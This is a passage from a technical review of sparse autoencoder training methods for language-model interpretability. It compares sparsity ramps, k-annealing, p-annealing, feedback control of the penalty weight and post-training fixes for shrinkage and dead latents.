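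Gao and colleagues report that their baselines "generally have few dead latents", about as few as their TopK SAEs or fewer. They don't specify whether the accompanying plot shows the GPT-2 or the GPT-4 baselines. If it shows the GPT-2 ones, none of the plotted baselines used a ramp. In either case, the low number of dead latents could also come from the initialization, since all their SAEs start with each encoder direction parallel to the matching decoder direction. In an ablation on a TopK SAE with 2 million latents, they attributed most of the reduction in dead latents to this initialization combined with an auxiliary loss for dead latents. A TopK SAE has no sparsity weight to ramp, so other measures can keep most latents alive without a ramp.

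*Jumping Ahead* is more informative because Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same 10,000-step ramp with several losses. One of their SAE types, the Gated SAE, computes one value to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its activation. They trained it with two versions of the loss.

| SAE | Sparsity penalty | Ramp | Resampling | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | L1 times column length | 5% of the run | no | under 1% |
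| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 baselines | L1 times column length | 5% of the run | no | few, if the plot shows these runs |
| Gated, original loss | L1, columns of length one | 10,000 steps | yes | about 40% at layer 20 |
| Gated, modified loss | L1 times column length | 10,000 steps | no | few enough not to need resampling |
| JumpReLU | L0 | 10,000 steps | no | few |

About 40% of latents died in the Gated SAEs trained with the original loss at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, even with both the ramp and resampling. A ramp of this length is therefore not enough to prevent dead latents. Changing the loss made resampling unnecessary, which fits Anthropic's view that the form of the penalty matters most. But the modified version also let an auxiliary loss train the decoder and started the decoder columns at length 0.1, so the new loss may not explain the whole improvement. It is also unclear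 whether the modified version would have done as well without a ramp.

Gao and colleagues raised the penalty over the same percentage of training as Anthropic, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same number of steps, so the two ramps probably cover very different amounts of data. If the GPT-4 baselines were trained for as long as the GPT-2 ones, which made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, a 5% ramp covered about 2.6 billion tokens, more than 60 times the 40 million in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ramp. If the purpose of the ramp is to give latents time to find a direction, the number of inputs they are trained on should matter more than the share of the run.

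### What a ramp does to a JumpReLU threshold

In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs, the penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the calculation for L1 does not carry over. They show that the gradient of the expected loss for the threshold $\theta_i$ is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold applies, $p_i$ is the probability density of that value, and $I_i$ measures how much the latent reduces the squared error on inputs that lie right at the threshold. The threshold rises while $I_i$ is smaller than $\lambda$ and settles where the two are equal. If the latent's value is the one that minimizes the squared error, switching it off at a value of $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to that error, so the balance point is $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ rises linearly from zero, the balance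 point therefore moves quickly at first and reaches half its final value a quarter of the way through the ramp.

The thresholds probably can't rise fast enough to keep up. The SAE learns $\log\theta_i$ with a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$, and Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Over 10,000 steps, $\log\theta_i$ can rise by roughly 0.7, which takes the threshold from its starting value of 0.001 to about 0.002. Activations in these runs are scaled to length one and have 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B, so the dot product of a random direction with an activation has a standard deviation of about 0.017. A threshold of 0.002 would still leave a random latent active on about 45% of inputs.

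This estimate comes from the published settings, and no one has measured it directly. If it is roughly right, the ramp ends before the penalty has made the SAE sparse. Starting at full weight would then have raised the thresholds at a similar speed, because Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient. The low starting threshold and low learning rate would delay sparsity more than the ramp does.

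### Ramping until the last step

By January 2025, Anthropic had extended the ramp to the entire run. The sparsity weight, now written $\lambda_S$, had a default final value of 20. The researchers give no reason for the longer ramp and again note that they have not extensively ablated their decisions.

They had also changed the SAE. It now uses JumpReLU, but the sparsity penalty trains all the weights involved in deciding which latents are active, as well as the thresholds. The penalty is

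$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(4\, z_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big),$$

where the hyperbolic tangent rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so the sum approximates the number of active latents. For a decoder column of length one, the slope of the penalty at $\lambda_S = 20$ is 80 for an activation just above zero and about 0.1 for an activation of 1. The L1 penalty of 2024 had a slope of 5 everywhere. At full weight, the new penalty thus presses much harder on weakly active latents, which are likely to include those that have not yet learned a useful direction. That could be a reason to introduce it more slowly, but it is an inference from the formula and Anthropic does not make the argument.

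Extending the ramp to the end of training also changes the effect of a given $\lambda_{final}$. The 2025 recipe lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, while $\lambda_S$ rises from 80% to 100% of its final value, so the SAE makes its smallest updates when the penalty is strongest. When each step is weighted by its learning rate, the average sparsity weight is about 45% of the final value, compared with 97% for a ramp over the first 5% of training with the same decay. Two SAEs with the same $\lambda_{final}$ and different ramps will probably finish with different L0 values, and any difference in dead latents could then come from the difference in sparsity.

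A fair test of ramp length would choose $\lambda_{final}$ separately for each ramp so that the final L0 values match, while keeping the form of the penalty, the initialisation and the treatment of dead latents fixed. Matching L0 takes care because it can change substantially when the loss terms barely do. Anthropic's researchers describe cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30%, although the reconstruction error and the L1 term changed by less than 1%. None of the papers and updates discussed here reports runs that differ only in ramp length, so the choice between ramping over 5% of training, 10,000 steps or the whole run is based on practice rather than a controlled comparison.

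### Starting with about 10,000 active latents

The 2025 recipe also controls how many latents are active before training begins. Anthropic's researchers use a sample of the data to choose each latent's encoder bias so that the latent is active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of latents. On average, about 10,000 latents are then active per input, however wide the SAE is. In an SAE with 10 million latents, each latent starts out active on 0.1% of inputs, or about 33 times in the first batch of 32,768, so every latent receives a gradient from the reconstruction error at the first step.

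For a wide SAE, Anthropic's method starts with fewer active latents than the usual alternative of setting all the biases to zero. With zero biases, about half of the latents would be active on a typical input, or 500,000 in an SAE with 1 million, compared with 10,000 under Anthropic's method. Ten thousand is still far more than the final L0, which is in the tens or hundreds.

The advantage of initializing each bias from data, rather than at zero, may be that it gives all latents an equal start. Model activations often share a large average component, and with zero biases, a latent whose direction points away from that average is rarely active. Suppose the average accounts for 90% of the squared length of the activations, and the rest varies equally in all directions. About one random latent in six would then be active on at most 0.13% of inputs, because activating it would take a fluctuation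 of at least three standard deviations.

This start also makes it risky to apply the full penalty immediately. In Anthropic's initialisation, decoder columns have a length of about 0.58, and an active latent has a value of at least 0.1. Each active latent therefore adds at least $\tanh(4 \times 0.1 \times 0.58) \approx 0.23$ to the sum in the penalty. With 10,000 active latents and $\lambda_S = 20$, the penalty would be at least 45,000, whereas an SAE that output only zeros would have a squared error of roughly $n$, or 768 for GPT-2 small. The first updates would therefore serve almost entirely to switch latents off. With the ramp, the penalty is zero at the first step, so reconstruction error can shape the latents for a while when many are active.

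Anthropic's researchers think the bias initialisation is important for avoiding dead latents. They also found a small additional loss on inactive latents extremely helpful for this, but they don't separate the initialisation's effect from that of the loss or the ramp. Stevens repeats the advice on initialisation in *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes last updated in November 2025, but uses Kaiming initialisation, a standard random scheme, in his own work. He doesn't compare the two.

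### Adjusting λ by feedback

Feedback control sets a target sparsity and adjusts $\lambda$ until the SAE meets it, whereas a ramp fixes $\lambda$ in advance and the final sparsity is known only after training. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback control to train an SAE that compresses a whole step of a language model's written reasoning into one sparse vector. A decoder then regenerates the text of that step from the vector and the preceding steps. The loss is the error in predicting the text plus $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the sparse vector.

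The rule averages the L1 norm over a window of training updates, compares the average $\bar{S}$ with a target $\tau$, and then changes the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda \cdot (1 + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\bar{S} - \tau)),\ \lambda_{min},\ \lambda_{max}\big).$$

The function sgn is $+1$ if the norm is above the target and $-1$ if it is below, and clip keeps the result between a lower and an upper limit. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight $\lambda$ rises or falls by 1% after each window, no matter how far the norm is from the target. $\lambda$ doubles after about 70 consecutive increases and reaches 100 times its starting value after about 460.

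If $\lambda$ starts low and the norm starts high, $\lambda$ rises exponentially until the SAE reaches the target, so the length of the ramp depends on the data. If the norm later falls below the target, $\lambda$ comes down again, whereas a fixed ramp would keep rising on schedule even if most latents had already stopped activating. However, feedback does not guarantee a period without a penalty. If $\lambda$ starts high, the penalty is strong from the first update, and the rule can weaken it by only 1% per window. Yang, Liu and colleagues adopted the rule to avoid tuning $\lambda$ by hand, and did not present it as a way to keep latents from dying.

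The rule controls the sum of the activations, not the number of active latents. With the same target of $\tau = 10$, an average of 29% of latents were active in the SAE built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 16% in the one built on Llama-3.2-1B. An SAE can also meet an L1 target by shrinking activations without switching any off. Yang, Liu and colleagues limit this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every latent, which would drown out very small activations.

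The choice of target affects the dictionary too. On grade-school mathematics problems, simple text patterns were best at predicting when each latent was active at $\tau = 10$, the most permissive of the three targets. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79 at $\tau = 10$, 61 at $\tau = 5$ and 53 at $\tau = 3$. These runs compare different targets, so we can't tell from them whether feedback produces better latents than a fixed ramp that ends at the same sparsity.

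Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a more direct way to reach a chosen L0 with JumpReLU SAEs. They replaced the usual penalty with

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{L_0^{target}} - 1 \right)^2$$

and set $\lambda = 1$. The cost of one more active latent now depends on how far the SAE is from its target. It is approximately

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L_0^{target}} \left( \frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{L_0^{target}} - 1 \right).$$

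For an SAE with 131,072 latents and a target of 70 active latents, this penalty is about 27 at the start, when half the latents are active, and 0.0004 when 71 are active. Apart from any brief initial ramp in $\lambda$, the pressure towards sparsity is therefore greatest early in training and fades as the SAE approaches the target, which is the opposite of what a ramp is meant to achieve.

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs trained this way finished close to their target L0 values and reconstructed about as well at a given L0 as SAEs trained with the usual penalty. JumpReLU SAEs, at least, do not seem to need sparsity pressure to build up slowly in order to reconstruct well. This may be because the thresholds move slowly, which would delay sparsity under both penalties. The experiment compared only reconstruction and sparsity, so differences in dead latents or interpretability could have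 gone unnoticed.

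## Starting with many active latents and reducing the number

A TopK SAE has no sparsity weight to ramp, so to make training less strict at the start, one begins with a larger $k$ and lowers it. Makhzani and Frey proposed this as a remedy for the k-means-like behaviour they saw at small $k$. For a target of 15 and a run of $E$ epochs, the schedule is

$$k(t) = \begin{cases} 100 - 85\,\dfrac{t}{E/2} & \text{for } t < E/2, \\[4pt] 15 & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

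Their unsupervised runs on handwritten digits lasted 5,000 epochs. Over a run of that length, $k$ would be about 79 at epoch 625, 58 at epoch 1,250, 36 at epoch 1,875, and 15 from epoch 2,500 onwards. With 1,000 hidden units, the share of units active on each image falls from 10% to 1.5%.

At $k = 15$, some units get too little training because the same units keep being selected. The limit alone would not cause this, since with 50,000 training images the average unit would still be selected 750 times per epoch, compared with 5,000 times at $k = 100$. Starting with a large $k$ lets units in the middle of the ranking train before selection becomes this uneven.

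Makhzani and Frey report no run without the schedule, so their paper does not show how many units it keeps in use. They do compare different values of $k$. A linear classifier trained on the hidden units misclassified 1.54% of digits at $k = 40$, 1.35% at $k = 25$ and 2.10% at $k = 10$. They also found that units learn small local details at $k = 100$ and longer strokes at lower $k$. The first half of the schedule can keep units in use, but those units must therefore change a good deal to suit the final $k$.

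### The schedule in later autoencoders

Later papers applied the same idea in different settings. *Bridging Simulations and Observations* (Zhou, Radev and colleagues, 2025) used it to avoid dead units in a variational autoencoder for galaxy images. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used it for SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and released its training code as an open library, Language-Model-SAEs. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compress embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare, to only two or four active latents.

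| Work | Data | $k$ at the start | Final $k$ | Length of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhzani and Frey | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | first 50% of training |
| Zhou and colleagues | galaxy images | 81 | 32 | first 7 of 38 epochs |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B activations | 4,096 | 50 | first 10% of training |
| Guo and colleagues | text and image embeddings | 64 | 2 | first 70% of training |

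Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Makhzani and Frey compare annealing $k$ with keeping it fixed. He and colleagues do, for an SAE with about 32,000 latents on layer 15. With annealing, almost every latent fired at least once per million tokens throughout training, whereas with a fixed $k$, latents that were silent at first began to activate only after about a third of the run. Both SAEs reached the same reconstruction error, but the annealed one reached it sooner. Neither needed an extra loss to revive dead latents. There is no sign here that annealing produced a better dictionary, although He and colleagues did not compare the interpretability of the two SAEs.

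The initialisation may explain part of the time saved. He and colleagues start the encoder as the transpose of a random decoder, with columns of length 0.5 in the smaller SAEs, so that the SAE reconstructs its input fairly well before any training. That works only if many latents are active. For random directions of this length, the expected squared error, as a fraction of the input's squared length, is about

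$$(1 - 2m)^2 + \frac{m}{2},$$

where $m$ is the average of $g^2$ over all latents, $g$ is a standard normal variable, and latents outside the top $k$ count as zero. With 4,096 active latents, $m$ is about 0.36 and the error about 26%. With 50, $m$ is about 0.016 and the error about 94%. An SAE that starts at $k = 50$ thus throws away nearly all the benefit of its initialisation, whereas an annealed one can adjust its latents while the reconstruction is still reasonable.

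At very small $k$, annealing has a much larger effect. Guo and colleagues call a unit dead if it is inactive on every sample. On ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, training directly at the target left about 70% of units dead at $k = 4$ and 90% at $k = 2$, even though their baseline already included an auxiliary loss for dead units and a second reconstruction term with $4k$ active units. When they started at $k = 64$ and lowered it linearly, far fewer units were dead at the end, and the number rose only slightly as $k$ reached 2. Annealing also made an image's nearest neighbour more likely to share its label at every sparsity level they tried.

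At $k = 2$, the paper's full method reduces dead units from 80% to 20% and raises accuracy by 14%. The method also adds a supervised loss and can retrain the model that produces the embeddings, so these gains can't all be attributed to annealing. In Llama Scope, silent latents recovered by themselves at $k = 50$, whereas most did not in this paper at $k = 2$. Gao and colleagues keep almost all latents alive at a fixed $k$ with an auxiliary loss, which is another reason to doubt that SAEs of ordinary sparsity need annealing.

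*SoftSAE* (2026) replaces the hard TopK cut-off with a smooth one during training. Annealing the target $k$ and the sharpness of the cut-off improved reconstruction modestly but consistently. The proposed reason is that annealing brings the soft selection used in training closer to the hard selection used afterwards, not that it affects dead latents.

### Why k should fall and not rise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested whether the direction of the change matters, which the experiments above do not show. Their synthetic data had 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and some features tended to occur together while others tended to exclude each other. They trained BatchTopK SAEs for 30,000 steps, moving L0 linearly to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for the last 5,000.

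The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. With too few active latents, an SAE reconstructs better if it mixes features. If two features usually occur together and only one latent may be active, a latent that points between them reconstructs the pair better than a latent for either one. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixed latents form a local minimum, which training does not fully escape when L0 rises later. When L0 is too high, there is no comparable pressure towards the wrong solution.

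This supports starting with many active latents rather than few, but it does not show that annealing beats a fixed $k$, because an SAE that had an L0 of 11 from the first step also learned the true features in the same synthetic model.

The theory also limits what any schedule can achieve. In a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialised an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents moved away from the correct features and became mixtures of them. They prove that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Annealing to $k = 2$ can therefore keep latents alive but still leave them mixed if the data contain more than two active features at a time. Mixed latents may be acceptable in a search system, which only needs accurate retrieval,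 but they are a serious problem for interpretability. Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If they are right, the choice of final $k$ matters more than the schedule used to reach it.

### Changing the shape of the penalty

ReLU SAEs have a counterpart to k-annealing that changes the form of the penalty and leaves its strength roughly constant. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, call it p-annealing. At training step $s$ the sparsity loss is

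$$L_{sparse}(s) = \lambda_s \sum_i z_i^{\,p_s}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every active latent contributes about 1 regardless of its size, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. The penalty on an activation of 10 is 1,000 times the penalty on one of 0.01 under L1, but only about four times at $p = 0.2$, which greatly reduces the pressure to shrink large activations.

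Karvonen and colleagues keep $p$ at 1 for 10,000 steps and then lower it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. Their runs use 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps, so the pure L1 stage is 27% of training and $p$ passes 0.6 at around step 23,300. They start at 1 rather than 0.2 because the penalty is not convex for $p < 1$, and in initial experiments training got stuck in local optima. At $p = 0.2$, the slope of the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$ is about 8 at an activation of 0.01 and only 0.2 at an activation of 1. A low $p$, like Anthropic's tanh penalty, therefore pushes barely active latents toward zero most strongly, which suggests one way training could get stuck.

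Changing $p$ also changes the size of the sum, and Karvonen and colleagues correct for this at every step:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_i z_i(x_j)^{p_s}}{\sum_{j}\sum_i z_i(x_j)^{p_{s+1}}},$$

where $j$ runs over the most recent batches. The penalty on those batches is then the same before and after the change in $p$. The correction turned out to be necessary. With a constant $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the result was worse than with a constant $p$ from the start. Karvonen and colleagues give no figures for this, and they did not set it up as a test of staging, but it is a case where weak sparsity pressure at the start did harm.

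They evaluated the method on small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where many features are known in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3". To measure coverage, they found the single latent that best predicts each such property and averaged the F1 scores. Across more than 500 SAEs per game, p-annealing consistently gave better coverage than a constant L1 penalty. P-annealing matched Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per forward pass, and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount, though in some cases the Gated SAEs preserved more of the language model's predictive performance. The best coverage of chess positions by any method was 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear classifiers trained on the labels.

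The gain over L1 could come from the final penalty rather than the gradual change. Separating the two would require a comparison with SAEs trained at $p = 0.2$ throughout, and the only evidence on that is the remark about initial experiments. None of the metrics counts dead latents. P-annealing also applies the penalty from the first step, so its results are not evidence for fitting reconstruction alone first.

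### Training on many values of k at once

Annealing exposes the SAE to large and small values of $k$ at different times. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, use all of them at every step. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the latents by activation for each input and forms a reconstruction $\hat{x}_j$ from the $j$ strongest, for every $j$ up to a maximum $K$. The loss is the average error,

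$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_j = b_{dec} + \sum_{i \in \text{top}_j} z_i d_i.$$

The strongest latent appears in all $K$ reconstructions, and the one ranked last appears in only one. The top latent therefore has to be useful alone, and each further latent has to reduce the remaining error. A running sum gives all the reconstructions in a single pass, so a training step took only slightly longer than for a TopK SAE with similarly optimised code (10.05 milliseconds compared with 9.92). Using only $j = 1$ and every eighth value after that gave equally good reconstructions. Using only $j = 1$, 64 and 128 made them clearly worse below 128 active latents.

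Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE with $K = 128$ and 65,536 latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B. At 32, 64 and 128 active latents, it reconstructed at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each value. Its score on an automated interpretability test was almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas the other SAEs tended to become less interpretable as $k$ grew. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that these results cover one language model and rely on automated scores.

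This could make a schedule unnecessary. In k-annealing, lower-ranked latents can no longer learn once $k$ has fallen. Here, up to 128 latents receive a gradient on every input until the end of training, while the terms with small $j$ train the SAE to work with few latents. The user can also choose $k$ after training, so there is no target to anneal towards.

There is less evidence on dead latents. Balagansky and colleagues counted latents that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. When they lowered $k$ after training, the hierarchical SAE kept significantly more latents in use than SAEs trained only at $k = 128$. With 128 active latents, all the SAEs had similar numbers of these nearly dead latents, so the new loss did no better than ordinary training at $k = 128$. An auxiliary loss may have narrowed the difference. The training code is adapted from that of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024),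 whose paper *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a loss and a fixed $k$. Balagansky and colleagues did not compare their SAE with an annealed one.

This probably works only if the largest value of $k$ is high. Guo and colleagues' baseline also trains on two values at once, $k$ and $4k$, but for a target of 2 the larger one is only 8, and about 90% of units still died. The small values may also cause a problem. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, every term with $j$ below the true L0 rewards latents that mix correlated features, and the hierarchical loss keeps those terms until the last step. An SAE annealed from above to a suitable $k$ never trains under a limit that low. Balagansky and colleagues' interpretability test might not reveal the difference, because a latent that mixes in a little of a second feature can still match a simple description of the first.

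## The opposite order: sparsity first, then training without the penalty

Ramps and k-annealing make sparsity strictest at the end of training. A removal schedule instead drops the penalty for the last stage to counter shrinkage, a bias that an L1 penalty leaves in every active latent however long training lasts.

### Why an L1 penalty makes activations too small

The L1 penalty that can silence a latent with a random direction also affects a latent with exactly the right one. The best activation is again $\max(0,\ x\cdot d - \lambda/2)$. If the input contains a single feature of strength $g$, so that $x = g\,d$, this becomes

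$$f^* = g - \lambda/2$$

whenever $g$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. The direction is perfect and the activation is still too low by $\lambda/2$. For $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE outputs 0.5 instead of 1. More training does not help, because this is the minimum of the loss.

The shortfall is a fixed amount, so weak activations lose the largest fraction of their value. At $\lambda = 5$, an activation that should be 3 comes out as 0.5. If two latents are active together and their directions have cosine $\rho$, each instead falls short by $\lambda / (2(1+\rho))$.

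Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents for each input, then re-optimising only the activation values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that represents 32 synthetic features in 8 dimensions. At an L0 of about 4, activations rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and by practically nothing in the TopK SAE. Squared error fell by 91% in the L1 SAE, but it also fell by 65% in the TopK SAE, which has no penalty to correct for. Much of the fall in error in such a test therefore probably comes from optimising the activations separately for each input instead of computing them in one encoder pass, so the change in average activation is better evidence of shrinkage.

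### Fine-tuning with the encoder frozen

Wright and Sharkey's remedy starts from a normally trained SAE. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose activations have 512 entries. Their loss divides the squared error by 512 and uses a penalty coefficient of 0.002, which corresponds to $\lambda \approx 1.02$ in our notation. The formula predicts that each active latent is too low by about 0.51. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

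That ratio slightly overstates shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that even an unbiased SAE produces reconstructions shorter than its inputs, because it leaves some of the input unexplained. If it misses 15% of the input's squared length, the expected ratio is about $\sqrt{0.85} \approx 0.92$.

Wright and Sharkey then inserted a scale factor $s_i$ for each latent between the encoder and the decoder,

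$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i s_i z_i d_i ,$$

and fine-tuned on 100 million tokens with reconstruction error as the only loss. They tried six sets of trainable parameters and froze everything else. The table gives averages over the six layers. The perplexity gap is the amount by which the language model's text prediction worsens when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Trained along with the scale factors | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Perplexity gap closed |
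|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | unchanged | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| decoder bias | unchanged | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| decoder weights and bias | unchanged | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| encoder bias | much higher | – | – |
| encoder and decoder biases | much higher | – | – |
| encoder weights and bias | much higher | – | – |

The control, which continued ordinary training for the same number of tokens, reduced the error by only 0.2% and closed 0.5% of the gap. Most of the fine-tuned versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens.

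Wright and Sharkey left the three encoder versions out of their main comparison because those SAEs were no longer sparse. The formula suggests that raised encoder biases caused this. Adding $\lambda/2$ to a latent's bias is the obvious way to undo a shortfall of $\lambda/2$, but it also activates the latent on every input where its pre-ReLU value was between $-\lambda/2$ and 0. With the encoder frozen, the same latents stay active on each input, and only their contributions change.

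A scale factor corrects the activations imperfectly, because it multiplies them while the penalty subtracts from them. For example, if a latent's activation should be 5 on half of its inputs and 10 on the other half, the encoder gives 2.5 and 7.5 at $\lambda = 5$. The best single factor is 1.4, which gives 3.5 and 10.5, so the weak activations are still too low and the strong ones are now too high. This factor still removes 80% of the squared error.

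The single-latent formula correctly predicts that latents with weak activations need larger scale factors, but it predicts no relationship between the scale factor and how often a latent is active. In the layer that Wright and Sharkey examined closely, latents that were active more often also needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of the frequency.

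### What the last stage cannot repair

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a fuller correction on a one-layer language model. They froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a scale and a shift for each latent, applied only when the original encoder activated that latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between the L1 SAE and their Gated SAE, which never applies the penalty to the activation values during training. They conclude that the Gated SAE also learns better encoder and decoder directions.

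Shrinkage can distort feature directions. Suppose two perpendicular features are both present and the SAE has learned both directions correctly. Each activation is too low by $\lambda/2$, so the remaining error is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(d_1 + d_2)$. The next gradient step moves the first decoder column along this error, and the part along $d_2$ tilts it towards the second feature. Features that often occur together therefore end up with slightly mixed columns. A final stage that trains the decoder can undo some of this, but the encoder has to stay as it was after training with the penalty. In Wright and Sharkey's runs, the average cosine between a column before and after fine-tuning was 0.983, or a turn of about 11 degrees.

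Dead latents also stay dead, because a scale factor has no effect on an activation of zero. Between 6 and 422 of the 2,048 latents in each layer never activated on the 100 million tokens, and fine-tuning barely changed the latents in this group.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes removing unwanted latents from an SAE, then training the decoder and scale factors on reconstruction alone with the encoder fixed. This corrects shrinkage and may also repair damage from the pruning.

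### A short final stage on the language model's output

Squared error treats all parts of an activation alike, although some affect the language model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training addresses this by running the rest of the language model on the reconstruction and penalising the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the method with this loss alone, while other versions add squared error. Either way, training takes a lot of compute because every step needs extra passes through the language model.

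Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked whether the output loss is needed from the start. He trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and used the combined loss only for the final 25 million:

$$L = \tfrac12\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

Recomputing $\alpha$ for every batch makes the two terms equal in size and keeps their total at the scale of the original squared error, so a sparsity weight chosen for the first stage should still suit the second. In practice, L0 drifted somewhat in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen added a rule that adjusts the L1 weight by 0.1% per step to keep L0 steady. Unlike Wright and Sharkey, he can train the encoder too, because the L1 penalty or TopK constraint remains in place throughout training.

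The short stage reduced the SAE's harm to text prediction by 20 to 50%. Karvonen also compared the staged SAEs with TopK SAEs trained on the combined loss for all 500 million tokens, with the data in the same order. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, the staged SAEs matched or beat the jointly trained ones at $k = 40$, 80 and 160, in about half the training time. At $k = 20$ they did worse and had not fully converged. The time saved can be much more than half when several SAEs share stored activations, which end-to-end training does not allow.

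Most of the correction seems to be simple. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Small adapters placed after the SAE achieved about 60%, but added almost nothing once the SAE had been fine-tuned. The latents learned by training on squared error were apparently already nearly good enough for the output loss.

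The effect on the dictionary is less clear. SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout scored notably lower than the staged ones on several tests in SAEBench, a suite of interpretability benchmarks, even though they predicted text about equally well. One of these tests checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city without altering others. Karvonen suspects the cause is correlation between neighbouring tokens, because end-to-end training cannot shuffle activations. But the staged SAEs in this comparison saw the same unshuffled data, so correlation alone can't explain the difference.

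When he applied the final stage to existing SAEs trained on shuffled data, the ReLU SAEs got better at matching single latents to known concepts and at the test with city facts, but worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. Changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. The case for this final stage is therefore strongest when faithful reconstruction is itself the goal, such as when researchers trace how latents contribute to an output and have to treat whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct as a separate component.

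### Lowering λ in classical sparse coding

Some sparse coding methods started with heavy sparsity long before SAEs existed. In the simplest form of sparse coding, the dictionary $D$ is known, and the task is to find the code $z$ for an input $x$ that minimises $\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. Continuation methods, also called homotopy methods, solve this first for a large $\lambda$ and then gradually lower $\lambda$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes an exact version, in which the solution is $z = 0$ at a large enough $\lambda$ and moves along straight segments as $\lambda$ falls. The algorithm therefore needs to compute only the points where the segments meet.

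If three perpendicular dictionary columns have dot products of 10, 6 and 1 with $x$, the shrinkage formula sets each entry of the code to the corresponding dot product minus $\lambda/2$, or to zero if that is negative.

| $\lambda$ | Code |
|---|---|
| 20 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 12 | (4, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (8, 4, 0) |
| 1 | (9.5, 5.5, 0.5) |

The strongest component enters first, the others join in order of strength, and the shrinkage fades as $\lambda$ falls.

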